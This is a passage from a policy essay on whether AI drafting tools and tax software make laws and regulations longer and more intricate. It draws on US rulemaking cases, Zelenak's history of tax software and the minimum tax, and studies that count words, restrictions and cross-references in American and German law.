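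Two other American governments have given AI narrower tasks. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a pilot in which AI would scan the state's regulations for duplication, needless wording and conflicts with statutes. San Francisco's City Attorney used a search tool from Stanford University to find the reports that the city's laws require officials to write, and proposed legislation to drop or combine many of them. Finding all these requirements by hand would have meant reading the whole municipal code.

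DOGE, the federal cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at first, had a much broader ambition. Its leaked presentation, which *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025, proposed having AI write the paperwork for eliminating regulations. According to the presentation, the program "automatically drafts all submission documents for attorneys to edit."

### The same tool in both directions

A tool that writes regulations can also help remove them. American agencies generally have to repeal a regulation through the same process they use to make one, which includes publishing a proposal, explaining the reasons for it and responding to public comments. An agency that wants fewer rules therefore has to write a lot of new text. The policy lawyer Jordan Ascher notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that the Treasury Department has reported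 a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

The Transportation Department's drafting plan could likewise serve deregulation. In June 2026, the department proposed to drop the requirement for brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the proposal as part of a wider effort to ease regulation. The report doesn't link AI to the proposal, but if Gemini had drafted it, it would have added to a count of AI-written rules even though it would reduce carmakers' duties.

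In most of these cases, the government used AI to pursue what it already wanted. Ohio, Virginia and DOGE set out to cut regulation and used AI to find or draft cuts. Rosário wanted a new ordinance and got one. Ascher observes that language models generally follow instructions and tend to give users the answers they want. If an official asks which rules are unnecessary, the model will probably list some, and if another asks what the same rules fail to cover, it will probably list gaps.

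This fits the view that politics decides, but it is not a strong test. The cases are few, and most are known because politicians publicised them, so they are likely to match those politicians' aims. None involved a large fall in firms' compliance costs, so they cannot show how lawmakers would respond to one. A better test would compare similar agencies under the same government that adopted drafting tools at different times. If the early adopters' rules gained more conditions and exceptions, drafting costs had been limiting detail. The same comparison could be made between industries that got compliance tools at different times.

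### Can cheap pruning offset cheap drafting?

The need for people to check AI's work limits how quickly agencies can add or remove rules. Ascher argues that agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can properly evaluate, and should avoid using it for tasks where checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work. For a government lawyer, checking a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with every relevant court decision is much harder than checking the rule against one decision.

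Public comments raise the same problem. An agency may receive thousands of significant comments on a proposal and must respond to them adequately. If an AI summary leaves out an important objection, a court may strike down the rule or repeal. Ascher suggests testing the system on old rulemakings, where staff have already read the comments, or comparing its summary with a sample that staff have picked themselves. More accurate models would need less correction, but officials would still have to defend the decision. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern by July 2026 that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

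To see how the amount of law would change, suppose a government overcomes these limits for both drafting and pruning. In an invented example, an agency has a code of 5 million words. Each year it adds 100,000 words and removes 2 percent of the existing text, also 100,000 words, so the code stays the same length.

| | Words added each year | Share removed each year | Length at which the code settles |
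|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 2% | 5 million words |
| AI triples drafting and pruning | 300,000 | 6% | 5 million words |
| AI triples drafting and doubles pruning | 300,000 | 4% | 7.5 million words |
| AI triples drafting only | 300,000 | 2% | 15 million words |

Pruning keeps pace with drafting only if it speeds up as much and continues every year. A single clean-up of a million words would shorten the code for a while but would not change the length at which it eventually settled. Ohio's cut of 2.2 million words, even if the figure is right, would offset only about seven years of additions at 300,000 words a year.

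The effect of pruning also depends on what text it removes. Software can easily find a duplicate paragraph or a reference to an office that no longer exists, but deleting these may shorten the code without changing what any firm has to know. Ending a report that nobody reads saves city staff some work but doesn't make the building regulations any simpler. New text, by contrast, usually deals with something that people are doing now. A government could therefore remove as many words as it adds and still end up with more conditions and exceptions in the rules that people use.

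Provisions that do make the law intricate are harder to remove. An exemption that once won a committee chairman's support may still have beneficiaries who would oppose its repeal. *Political Kludges* (Kawai, Lang and Li, 2014) models policies whose parts are so entangled that they are difficult to undo. In the model, successive governments add new rules to existing ones, so simple policies remain simple and complex ones grow more complex. The model predicts that complexity will emerge and persist where political power is balanced, policymakers are ideologically extreme and the legislative process obstructs change.

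AI could help with part of this problem by tracing which provisions depend on one another, so that legislators could remove one without breaking the rest. It would help less where legislators tangled the provisions on purpose or where each one has supporters. A firm that would lose money from a repeal will oppose it however clearly the software shows the connections.

If AI makes rules easier to write and repeal, the law could also change more often without getting longer. Schneier and Sanders point out that a new governing party often hurries to change as much policy as it can, and that AI could help it revise the law wholesale. If one party used AI to add rules and the next used it to repeal them, the legal code might be the same length after eight years as it was at the start, but firms would have had to adjust twice. In Gratton and colleagues' model, officials still working through the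 first set of reforms would also be slower to carry out the second.

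## What happened to tax law when software took over the arithmetic

The closest past parallel to automated compliance came between the 1980s and the 2000s, when computers took over the arithmetic on most American income tax returns. In *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era*, the law professor Zelenak (2010) argued that Congress responded by subjecting millions of ordinary taxpayers to calculations it would once have thought unreasonable.

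### The end of the pencil

When people filled in tax returns by hand, lawmakers had a political reason to avoid long calculations. Taxpayers who did their own returns would have complained about the work, and those who paid a preparer would have complained about the bill. Even preparation firms might have objected, despite the extra business, if they could not find enough staff able to do the sums.

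This limit mattered most for provisions that applied to many people. Congress was willing to write very intricate rules for companies with advisers. The 1954 tax code had a section on "collapsible corporations" that required dozens of calculations just to find out whether it applied, according to *Simplicity Lost* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022).

Software reached paid preparers first. H&R Block, the giant of the industry, used none until 1990 and finished switching to it in 1993. Zelenak gives these shares of returns prepared on computers:

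| Tax year | All returns | Returns by paid preparers | Returns by taxpayers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 13% | About 25% | Very few |
| 1997 | 67% | 87% | 45% |
| 2006 | 89% | 98% | 71% |

Software helped people only modestly with keeping records and entering data. But once the data were entered, Congress could require any calculation it liked, and the computer would do it in milliseconds.

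Handheld financial calculators may have led the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to change one tax rule. The IRS used to let people work out the interest on certain instalment loans with the Rule of 78s, an easy but inaccurate shortcut. In 1982 Hewlett-Packard released the first mass-market handheld financial calculator, and in 1983 the IRS stopped accepting the shortcut for most loans. The ruling did not mention calculators, so Zelenak infers the connection from the timing.

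### A tax that people have to calculate twice

Zelenak's first main example is the alternative minimum tax. In January 1969 the Treasury secretary told Congress that 21 households with incomes above $1 million had paid no income tax two years earlier. Congress created a minimum tax that year to stop wealthy people from using deductions and exclusions to avoid tax altogether.

Since 1978 the tax has worked as a second calculation. A taxpayer works out her regular tax, then starts again with a broader measure of income that allows fewer deductions, subtracts an exemption and applies a different set of rates. If the second result is higher, she pays the difference on top of her regular tax.

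The minimum tax applied to 20,000 taxpayers in 1970 and 1.3 million in 2001. The number reached 4.1 million in 2007, mainly because Congress cut the regular tax in 2001 and 2003 without matching cuts to the minimum tax. By then the tax was missing its original target, applying to 47 percent of taxpayers with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000 but only 37 percent of those above $1 million. People often owed it because they lived in a high-tax state or had children. State and local taxes made up about 71 percent of the deductions and exclusions it disallowed in 2006, and personal exemptions, which families claimed for each member, made up another 19 percent.

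About 80 percent of returns for 2001 were prepared on computers, so Congress had little reason to fear complaints about the extra arithmetic. Zelenak does not claim to know what Congress would have done if people had still prepared returns by hand.

### Benefits that shrink as income rises

The second example is the phase-out, a formula that gradually reduces a tax benefit as income rises. The 1954 code had one, for childcare costs, and Congress added another in 1975 with a credit for low-paid workers. More followed in the 1980s. In 1990 Congress began phasing out personal exemptions and itemised deductions (the ones people list individually) for higher earners. In 1997 it created a child tax credit, two education credits, a deduction for student loan interest and two kinds of savings account, each with its own phase-out.

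By 1998 the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation had listed 18 phase-outs that altered people's tax rates. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the IRS who represents taxpayers, later estimated that phase-outs affected more than 70 million of the 138 million individual returns for 2006.

Two deductions from the 2025 tax law show how a phase-out changes someone's tax rate. The first takes $6,000 off the taxable income of people aged 65 or over. The second covers up to $10,000 of interest on a loan for a new car assembled in the United States. A single person starts to lose the first deduction at an income of $75,000 and the second at $100,000, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. Each extra $1,000 of income then removes $60 of the first deduction and $200 of the second, according to *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Makes the Individual Income Tax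 More Complex*, by Muresianu, Cluggish and Walker at the Tax Foundation, a think tank.

Take a single woman of 67 who earns $104,000 in 2026 and pays $3,000 in interest on such a loan. Her official tax rate on extra income is 22 percent. If she earns another $1,000, she also loses $260 of deductions, so her taxable income rises by $1,260. She owes 22 percent of that, or $277.20, which makes her real rate on the extra income 27.7 percent. The rate would be different if she earned more or less:

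| Income | Official rate | Deductions lost on the next $1,000 | Extra tax | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 22% | $60 | $233.20 | 23.3% |
| $104,000 | 22% | $260 | $277.20 | 27.7% |
| $120,000 | 22% | $60 | $233.20 | 23.3% |

The rate on her next dollar falls again at $120,000 because she has already lost the whole car deduction. At $104,000 that rate is higher than it is at $120,000, and higher than the official 24 percent for the next tax bracket.

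Tax software would give her the correct total, but she would have to enter an income $1,000 higher and compare the two totals to discover the 27.7 percent. She would probably do this after the end of the year, too late to decide whether the extra work was worth it. In Kaplow's model, making the law easy to learn is valuable because firms learn it before they act. Tax software made the law easy to apply afterwards, which is much less useful for guiding conduct.

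Zelenak objects that such provisions turn the tax into a "black box", so people cannot judge whether the rules are fair and incentives don't work as intended. Before 2009, for instance, someone could buy a hybrid car for the advertised tax credit and find out later that the minimum tax had cancelled it.

Zelenak also thinks most phase-outs are unnecessary. If Congress wants a new adoption credit to cost less, it can give the credit to everyone and slightly raise the official rates on high incomes. The effect on the budget would be the same, and people could see what they were paying. Zelenak considered tax rules that only software makes practical, such as a rate that changes with every dollar of income, but found no convincing example of a desirable one.

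### Does software keep taxpayers calm?

A writer for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, once asked a staff member of the House committee that writes tax bills why people would put up with an especially complex measure it had just approved. "Turbo Tax," he replied with a smile. This is one remark by an unnamed official, but it shows that someone close to the drafting had thought about how software would let Congress pass more complex tax laws without taxpayers rejecting them.

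The tax historian Joseph Thorndike argued in 2005 that when Congress complicates the tax code, people turn to software and preparers for relief, which protects bad policy from the anger it would otherwise cause. In a later post, a Tax Policy Center writer whose 2011 return ran to 59 pages proposed banning software and paid preparers for a year to see what happened.

Road tolls offer some indirect support. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that tolls were as much as 40 percent higher on roads where drivers paid electronically than they would otherwise have been. Her explanation, as described in *Old George Orwell Got it Backward* (Slemrod 2009), is that drivers notice a toll less when they do not have to hand over the money. The comparison with tax software is loose, though, because electronic tolling makes the payment less noticeable, whereas tax software shows users the total and hides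 only the calculation.

People who use tax software still dislike filing. Benzarti and Wallossek (2023), in *Rising Income Tax Complexity*, surveyed 796 American taxpayers, 85 percent of whom filed their own returns. The survey was run on an online platform, so it probably over-represents people who are comfortable with computers. Even so, 77 percent found filing tedious, and 46 percent chose the strongest available answer in favour of simpler taxes. Those who filed their own returns spent on average 2.2 hours using the software, 1.4 hours looking for forms and receipts, and 0.8 hours learning about tax law.

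This kind of annoyance may be too mild to change votes. Also, much of the complexity is in deductions and credits that lower people's taxes. A parent who gets a smaller child credit than she expected still gets a credit, and might not protest even if she had done the sums by hand.

### What else could have complicated the tax

Zelenak accepts that proving software caused Congress to act as it did would probably be impossible, but considers software the simplest explanation. The timing fits only partly. The phase-outs of 1954 and 1975 came before any tax software, and Congress passed those of 1986 when about one return in eight came from a computer. The two from 1990, which Zelenak condemns most strongly, came when H&R Block was only testing software. The rush of phase-outs in 1997 fits better, but the pace then slowed even though software kept spreading.

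The instructions for the main tax form had also been growing for decades. The National Taxpayers Union (2013), a group that campaigns for lower taxes, reports that they ran to 17 pages in 1965, 39 in 1975, 52 in 1985, 84 in 1995 and 142 in 2005. They more than doubled in the decade before the first tax software appeared, and grew by less than 70 percent in each of the two decades when software took over. Page counts are a crude measure of intricacy, but they show no obvious break in the trend when people stopped doing their taxes by hand.

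The minimum tax could spread without anyone deciding to complicate it. Leiserson and Rohaly (2007) attributed its growth to the tax cuts that began in 2001 and to Congress's failure to adjust it for inflation, which left more people with incomes above the exemption as wages and prices rose. They projected that the tax would affect more than 23 million people in 2007, up from about 4 million in 2006, if the law did not change. Congress then temporarily raised the exemption again, and the tax affected 4.1 million people in 2007. Software evidently had not made Congress willing to impose the tax on 23 million people. But it is unclear whether Congress was worried about the extra arithmetic or the higher taxes, since those people would have faced both.

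Congress had a revenue motive for phase-outs. The two from 1990 worked almost exactly like a rise in tax rates for higher earners, without the political trouble of announcing one. Those attached to new credits limited the credits' cost. Budget procedure can also give Congress a motive for complicated provisions. In Accounting Today's *'Stealth' tax is back*, a tax analyst says the Senate's budget rules probably explain why the 2025 law tightened the minimum tax. Benzarti and Wallossek note that the ten-year period over which Congress measures costs encourages provisions that expire.

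Some deductions have a floor. For example, people can deduct only the part of their medical costs above a certain share of their income. Floors are about as awkward to calculate as phase-outs, and software made both easy, but only phase-outs multiplied. In his essay, Zelenak argues that this is because floors are badly suited to hiding a rate increase or aiming a benefit at the middle class. If that is right, software made calculations politically easier to require, and Congress chose the ones that served its purposes rather than adding calculations of every kind.

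The companies that sell the software have a motive too. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and H&R Block have lobbied against proposals for the government to fill in people's returns. Benzarti and Wallossek cite research that found the IRS could do this for more than 40 percent of returns, and most people in their own survey would pay for this service. The lobbying protects the market for software but does not put phase-outs into the law, so its effect on intricacy is more likely to be indirect. A tax preparation firm that relied on clerks had some reason to resist rules they could not apply, while a software company has very little.

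Comparing states avoids some of the difficulty of studying a single legislature. *The Etiology of Tax Complexity* (Slemrod 2005) measured the complexity of state income taxes by counting the lines on the forms and the pages in the instruction booklets. In 2000, states that paid their legislators more tended to have more complex taxes, as did states with lower voter turnout. Well-paid legislators may produce complexity as part of their job, or states that want an active government may choose both professional legislators and complicated taxes. The turnout result suggests that an engaged public discourages complexity, which fits the idea that Congress can add more when people are not angry. But taxpayers in every state could buy tax software by 2000, so its arrival cannot easily explain the large differences in complexity between states.

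Party politics may explain some of the differences. Rodríguez (2025), in *Political Competition and Tax Expenditures*, used a language model to find exemptions, deductions and credits in 121 years of state laws. Close elections led legislatures to pass fewer of them overall, but when elections were close, Republican-led legislatures passed many more than Democratic-led ones, a gap equal to about 45 percent of the average. Rodríguez interprets this as a way to lower taxes on the rich without voters noticing. Most of the laws are older than tax software, so legislators evidently had political reasons to complicate taxes long before computers made complicated taxes easy to calculate.

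Political motives and easier calculation can together make tax law more intricate. Slemrod describes a theory by the political economists Walter Hettich and Stanley Winer, in which parties competing for votes want to treat different groups of voters as differently as they can, and only the cost of administering the tax limits them. On that view, politicians always wanted more distinctions than people could handle by hand, and software let them add some.

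A study of income tax withholding shows what a stronger test would look like. American states began requiring employers to withhold income tax from wages at different times between the 1940s and the 1970s. *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (Dušek 2006) used these differences in timing and found that withholding immediately raised income tax collections by 24 percent at the same tax rates. The study is about revenue, so it does not settle whether easier compliance makes tax law more intricate. Comparing states where tax software spread early with states where it spread late could come much closer to an answer.

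### The warnings that Congress ordered

Congress tried to limit how complicated it made tax law. A 1998 act required the IRS to report every year on the sources of complexity, and the Joint Committee on Taxation to analyse the complexity of any tax bill that would affect many individuals or small businesses.

In its first annual report, in 2000, the IRS named the minimum tax as one of three main sources of complexity. The next year, the Joint Committee warned that the proposed tax cuts would expose 18 million more returns to the minimum tax by 2010. Congress passed the cuts anyway. By the time Zelenak wrote, the IRS had never sent a second annual report, and there was no public sign that anyone in Congress had complained. The Joint Committee had also declined to analyse a bill with a new credit for first-time home buyers, saying the credit would not apply widely.

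Blank and Osofsky reached similar conclusions twelve years later. They found that the committee's analyses were often vague or misleading and came too late to affect the bills. They also blamed Congress for not giving either body enough money to do the work.

In 2001 Congress had an official estimate of the compliance burden, and it made no visible difference. That matters for the argument that lawmakers will respond when AI makes compliance cheaper. Perhaps members of Congress never cared much about the burden, as Teles's account of school funding would suggest, or perhaps they knew that software would handle most of it. Zelenak concluded that reports would not help and proposed an informal test instead. Under this test, someone with ordinary finances, basic arithmetic and a calculator should be able to complete a return by hand, even if nobody does.

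### The minimum tax shrinks and new phase-outs appear

Parts of tax law became simpler even after software took over the arithmetic. In 2017 Congress cut back the alternative minimum tax by raising the exemption and increasing the income at which people start to lose it, from $160,900 to $1 million for a married couple. The Tax Policy Center's *How did the TCJA change the AMT?* reports that the law also scaled back the deductions that had most often caused people to owe the tax. Muresianu and colleagues report that the number of returns paying it fell from 5.1 million in 2017 to 244,000 in 2018. The same law led many people to stop itemising their deductions and suspended both of the 1990 phase-outs, which Congress permanently repealed in 2025.

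The calculation itself proved harder to get rid of. In 2017 taxpayers filed 10.8 million minimum tax forms, about two for each return that owed the tax. Since then they have filed an average of 6 million a year, although only 150,000 to 250,000 returns a year owed the tax between 2018 and 2022. That is roughly thirty forms for each return that owed it. It is hard to imagine this lasting if taxpayers had to do the calculation by hand, and Congress has been slow to relieve them of it.

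The 2025 law then added four temporary deductions, each with a phase-out. These are the figures for a single person:

| Deduction, 2025 to 2028 | Maximum | Income at which it starts to shrink | Lost per extra $1,000 of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 or over | $6,000 | $75,000 | $60 |
| Interest on car loans | $10,000 | $100,000 | $200 |
| Tips | $25,000 | $150,000 | $100 |
| Overtime | $12,500 | $150,000 | $100 |

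From 2026, the minimum tax exemption shrinks twice as fast as before as income rises. A single person in the affected range above $500,000 loses 50 cents of the exemption for each extra dollar of income, so each extra dollar adds $1.50 to the income subject to the minimum tax. At the minimum tax's 28 percent rate, the tax on that extra dollar is 42 cents, or 42 percent, compared with a top official income tax rate of 37 percent. A financial planner told Accounting Today that it is "almost impossible" to estimate the minimum tax without software.

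The 2017 and 2025 laws suggest that software leaves Congress free to make tax law simpler or more complex. Congress can simplify when that suits its other aims, as when it wanted to cut taxes in 2017, and it can add phase-outs without worrying that voters will have to calculate them.

### More arithmetic, but still rules

The tax became more intricate through changes to existing rules. The minimum tax and the phase-outs are rules that modified other rules. When the IRS gave up the Rule of 78s, it replaced an easy formula with a more accurate one. None of these changes turned a standard into a rule, so the history of tax software gives some support to the prediction that cheap compliance will make rules more detailed, but almost none to the prediction that it will lead lawmakers to abandon standards.

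Tax software is a weak test of the second prediction, because it does arithmetic and leaves most of the judgement to the user. It can work out what a self-employed hairstylist owes, but she has to know whether she is self-employed. Language models can read her contract and offer an opinion, which might help with standards in the way McGinnis and Wasick expect.

Congress has also asked for information that software did not make easier to find. To claim the car loan deduction, a taxpayer has to know where the car was finally assembled and give its identification number. For the overtime deduction, payroll departments have to separate the extra half of "time and a half" from the rest of a worker's pay, a distinction that comes from labour law and was new to the tax code. Congress apparently wanted to cut taxes for car buyers and hourly workers enough to require the extra records, whether or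 not software could help with them.

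## What counts of laws and regulations show

If cheaper legal work generally makes law more intricate, bodies of law other than income tax should also have become more intricate as computers spread through law firms and compliance departments. Researchers have counted the pages, words, commands and cross-references in American and German law over several decades. Their counts leave little doubt that law has grown, but they are weaker evidence about its intricacy and almost no evidence about the balance between rules and standards.

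### Pages

American agencies publish proposed rules, final rules and notices every working day in the Federal Register. The text of the final rules then goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the regulations in force. The number of pages added to the Register in a year therefore measures agencies' activity that year, while the length of the Code measures how much regulation has accumulated.

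Official figures from the Federal Register (2023) show how the Code has grown:

| Decade | Pages at the start | Pages at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 22,877 | 54,834 | 140% |
| 1970–1980 | 54,834 | 102,195 | 86% |
| 1980–1990 | 102,195 | 126,893 | 24% |
| 1990–2000 | 126,893 | 138,049 | 9% |
| 2000–2010 | 138,049 | 165,494 | 20% |
| 2010–2020 | 165,494 | 186,644 | 13% |

The Code had 190,627 pages at the end of 2023, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026), an annual survey from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation. Crews concedes that page counts are a poor measure, since a short rule can cost more than a long one. The Register also includes corrections, presidential statements and blank pages. Repeals need new text too, so a government that cuts many regulations can make the Register longer.

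### Binding words

RegData, a project that began in 2012, counts commands instead of pages. Its software searches the Code for "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited", and counts each appearance as one restriction (McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023, *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide*). A separate series counts conditional terms such as "if", "except", "unless" and "provided that", and divides the total by the number of sentences so that regulations do not score higher just for being long.

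An invented regulation on solvents shows what these counts pick up. It starts as "A garage must store used solvent in a sealed drum." An agency might rewrite it in any of three ways:

- **Split:** "A garage must store used solvent in a drum. It must seal the drum."
- **Exception:** "A garage must store used solvent in a sealed drum unless it holds under 20 gallons of a type listed in section 12 and produces under 200 gallons a year."
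- **Standard:** "A garage must store used solvent safely."

| Version | Words | Restrictions | Conditional terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Split | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Exception | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Splitting the sentence doubles the number of restrictions, though the garage has the same duties as before. Adding the exception leaves that number unchanged, even though the owner now has to check two quantities and look up a list in another section. The conditional count rises by only one, because the software counts the single "unless" and not the tests that follow it. The standard has the same restriction and conditional counts as the original rule.

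Even a sentence that relaxes a rule can be counted as a new restriction. For example, a sentence telling small garages that they are "not required" to seal their drums contains "required", one of the five binding terms.

The restriction count can also fall when nobody's duties have changed. It dropped by 5,606 between 2021 and 2022, to 1,315,435, one of only a few declines since 1970. McLaughlin and colleagues traced most of this drop to two actions by the Environmental Protection Agency, which had moved requirements from the Code to separate documents that the Code incorporates by reference. Firms still had to follow these requirements, but now had to find them in the other documents. RegData's complexity scores also dropped abruptly between 2016 and 2017, but only because the format of the government's files had changed.

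### Cross-references

Someone who reads a section that cites another section has to read both. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measured how often sections cite other sections in the federal statutes of the United States and Germany. It represented each country's statutes as a network for each year from 1994 to 2018. Every chapter, section and smaller division was a point linked to the division that contained it, and each section was also linked to the sections it cited.

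American statutes grew over the period by 51 percent in words, 53 percent in cross-references, and 83 percent in chapters, sections and other divisions. In Germany, words grew by 64 percent, cross-references by 81 percent and divisions by 34 percent. Katz and colleagues suggest that the two countries fit new material into old law differently, Americans by adding divisions and Germans by adding cross-references. Both methods make law harder to navigate, because a reader has to look in more places to piece together a rule.

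Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Law Over Time*, added regulations and covered 1998 to 2019. Dividing their totals for cross-references by their totals for words gives a rough measure of intricacy that does not rise merely because there is more law:

| Body of federal law | Growth in words | Growth in cross-references | Cross-references per 1,000 words, 1998 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
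| US statutes | 41% | 40% | 5.3 and 5.2 |
| US regulations | 92% | 159% | 3.1 and 4.1 |
| German statutes | 54% | 67% | 17.3 and 18.8 |
| German regulations | 39% | 41% | 8.6 and 8.7 |

By this measure, American regulations became about a third more interconnected, German statutes slightly more so, and the other two hardly changed. American statutes grew by more than six million words without becoming denser in references.

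The rise for American regulations may partly reflect how references were counted. The software recognised only references to particular sections, written in standard ways, and Coupette and colleagues acknowledge that the Code contains many other kinds. If agencies had switched from citing whole chapters to citing sections, the count would have risen without any new connections. New references also tend to go to sections that are already heavily cited, so a lawyer who knows those sections well may not find the law a third harder to use.

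Even the number of words is uncertain. Coupette and colleagues found that the Code nearly doubled in words between 1998 and 2019, but its official page count rose by only 38 percent. Both figures can be right only if the average page grew from about 325 words to about 453. Changes in layout or in the electronic files could account for some of that increase.

Katz and colleagues also measured growth by subject, by grouping chapters that cite one another heavily and following each group from year to year. Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and tax, environmental and immigration law also grew strongly. They conclude that the main cause was the expansion of the welfare state and of the taxes that pay for it. But computers do much of the calculation in benefits, banking and tax, so the same pattern would appear if software had made detailed rules easier to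 impose.

### Conditions in state law

Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025), in *More Laws, More Growth?*, come closer to counting the conditions themselves. They analysed the laws that all 50 American states passed from 1965 to 2012. Their software used the grammar of each sentence, including its subject, main verb and any negation, to find legal provisions, such as a ban or a grant of authority. It classed a provision as contingent if the sentence contained a term like "if", "unless" or "provided that".

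An earlier version of the paper, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2022), reports that the share of provisions that were contingent fell slightly, from 19.3 percent in the 1970s to 18.6 percent in the 2000s. Computers arrived in law offices during those decades, so if cheaper legal work made law more conditional, the share should have risen. This is limited evidence against such an effect, though, because a provision with five exceptions counts the same as a provision with one. The total number of conditions in force could also have grown a great deal while the contingent share of new provisions stayed level.

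Ash and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether more detailed law helps or harms a state's economy. A simple comparison would not settle this, since a growing economy may itself need more law. They therefore looked for changes in lawmaking that came from outside the state. States often copy one another's statutes, so the researchers predicted each state's legislative output from how much other states were legislating on each topic and how much of the state's own law had covered that topic in 1955–1964.

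They found that 10 percent more legislation of this kind raised growth in output per person by about 0.15 percentage points over two years, compared with an average of 3.1 points. The gain was about 0.6 points for contingent provisions. They explain this by arguing that vague or incomplete law discourages firms from making specialised investments, because firms cannot tell how the state will treat them later. Consistent with this, the effect was largest in industries that depend on custom-made inputs, and smaller where a state's law was already detailed.

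Other researchers have linked federal regulation to slower growth. Ash and colleagues think their own result may differ because states tend to copy laws that have worked elsewhere. On the economics site VoxEU, they warn that more complete law might bring only "over-complexification" in countries with weaker institutions. Their data include repeals and laws that deregulate, which they could not cleanly separate from the rest.

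If legislatures pass more law when they can copy another state's text, then the work of drafting has been holding them back, and a language model would reduce that work for every subject. But a copied statute also comes with a record of how it worked in the other state, which a new statute drafted by a model would lack.

### Deregulation in 2025 and 2026

An American executive order in early 2025 required agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every regulatory one. The different measures give very different impressions of what happened next. These figures come from Crews and from McLaughlin (2026), in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*:

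| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pages in the Federal Register, 2025 | 60,917, down 43% from 2024 |
| Final rules, 2025 | 2,441, down 25% from 2024 |
| Deregulatory actions, by the White House's count for fiscal 2025 | 646, against 5 significant regulatory actions |
| Deregulatory actions that affected the Code | 218 |
| Words in the Code, first year of the administration | Down 0.57% |
| Restrictions in the Code, first year of the administration | Down 0.87% |

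The fall in pages looks dramatic mainly because 2024 set a record. Agencies usually hurry to finish rules in a president's last year and slow down in the next president's first. McLaughlin compares first years and finds 62,684 pages in 2001, 61,950 in 2017 and 61,584 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a university count that differs slightly from Crews's.

The Code lost about 611,000 words. At the average pace that Coupette and colleagues found for 1998 to 2019, it would have gained that many in about four months.

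Rulemaking then picked up. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026) counted 1,932 final rules and 54,655 pages with roughly a third of 2026 still to go. At that pace the year would end with about 3,000 rules and 85,000 pages. Some of the increase may well come from rules that repeal earlier ones.

Agencies issue fewer final rules than in the late 1990s, when they issued around 4,500 a year, but the rules appear to be longer. The Federal Register has grown over the same period, and the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) suggests that individual rules may be increasing in scope and complexity. The Register's length is only indirect evidence of this, since agencies also have to publish their reasons and their replies to comments there.

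McLaughlin and a colleague, Dariel Rozinsky, classified final rules by their content to find out what the 2025 changes did. They identified 481 of 2,334 rules as deregulatory, including 162 repeals and 128 that were only delays. One repeal removed a part of the Code that contained only a cross-reference to other rules, so it shortened the Code without relieving anyone of a duty.

Other changes reduced the law's burden while making it more intricate, or at least no simpler. The Treasury's financial crimes office exempted American companies from a duty to report who owns them. Foreign companies still have to report, with new deadlines. Far fewer companies now have to file, but the duty depends on whether a company counts as domestic or foreign.

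The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide regulations on how agencies should assess the environmental effects of their projects. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) describes how agencies are rewriting their own procedures in response. A developer who needs permits from three agencies may have more differences between procedures to keep track of, despite having less text to read in the Code of Federal Regulations.

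The European Union's simplification packages raise the same measurement problem. The first, which the European Commission proposed in February 2025, aimed to exempt many companies from sustainability reporting by raising the company-size threshold. Changing one number in a directive can spare thousands of firms a report without making the directive shorter or less intricate.

### Did law grow faster once software spread?

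Lawyers began searching case law by computer in the 1970s, and by the 1990s most had a computer on their desk. The Code of Federal Regulations grew fastest in the 1960s and 1970s, before most lawyers had a desk computer, when the federal government was expanding its regulation of pollution, workplace safety and consumer products. It grew slowest in the 1990s, as people began using software to prepare most tax returns. Growth sped up after 2000 but never returned to its earlier rate.

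The growth of American statutes has not sped up either. Coupette and colleagues found that the number of divisions in the US Code rose by about 4 percent a year until 2010 and about 2 percent a year afterwards, although legal software kept improving.

The best evidence that software makes law more intricate is the growth of cross-references in American regulations. They multiplied much faster than the text while agencies could search the Code electronically and readers could follow a reference with a click. However, the series starts in 1998, so nobody can tell from it whether the increase began with the software or long before.

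These trends count against the claim that software caused a general surge in law. They do not rule out a smaller effect, because law might have grown more slowly without computers. The trends can't isolate software's effect because too much else was changing, including which party held power and what voters wanted from government.

These measures also don't separate rules from standards. Comparing counts of words like "reasonable" with counts of numbers and dates could misclassify provisions, because an agency that defines "reasonable" as "within 30 days" has written a rule with the vocabulary of a standard. It would work better to have people read a sample of provisions from different years and ask Clermont's question about each: does it work as a yes/no checklist, or does someone have to place the facts on a scale? Once a language model's answers on the sample matched those of the human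 readers, it could classify the rest, as Rodríguez's did with tax exemptions. Diver's proposed experiment, in which people apply a law to hypothetical cases, would test whether they agree on how to apply provisions that look like rules.

### A test that could find an effect

National totals combine the effect of compliance software with the effects of everything else that happened in the same years. Comparing fields of law within one country would remove much of this problem, because the software reached different fields at different times, while a recession or a change of government affects many fields at once.

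Suppose importers started preparing customs declarations with software in 1995, while fishing boats went on filling in logbooks by hand until 2010. A researcher counts the conditional terms per 100 sentences in each field's regulations (all figures are invented):

| | 1985 | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | 32 | 40 | 58 |
| Fishing | 36 | 42 | 51 |

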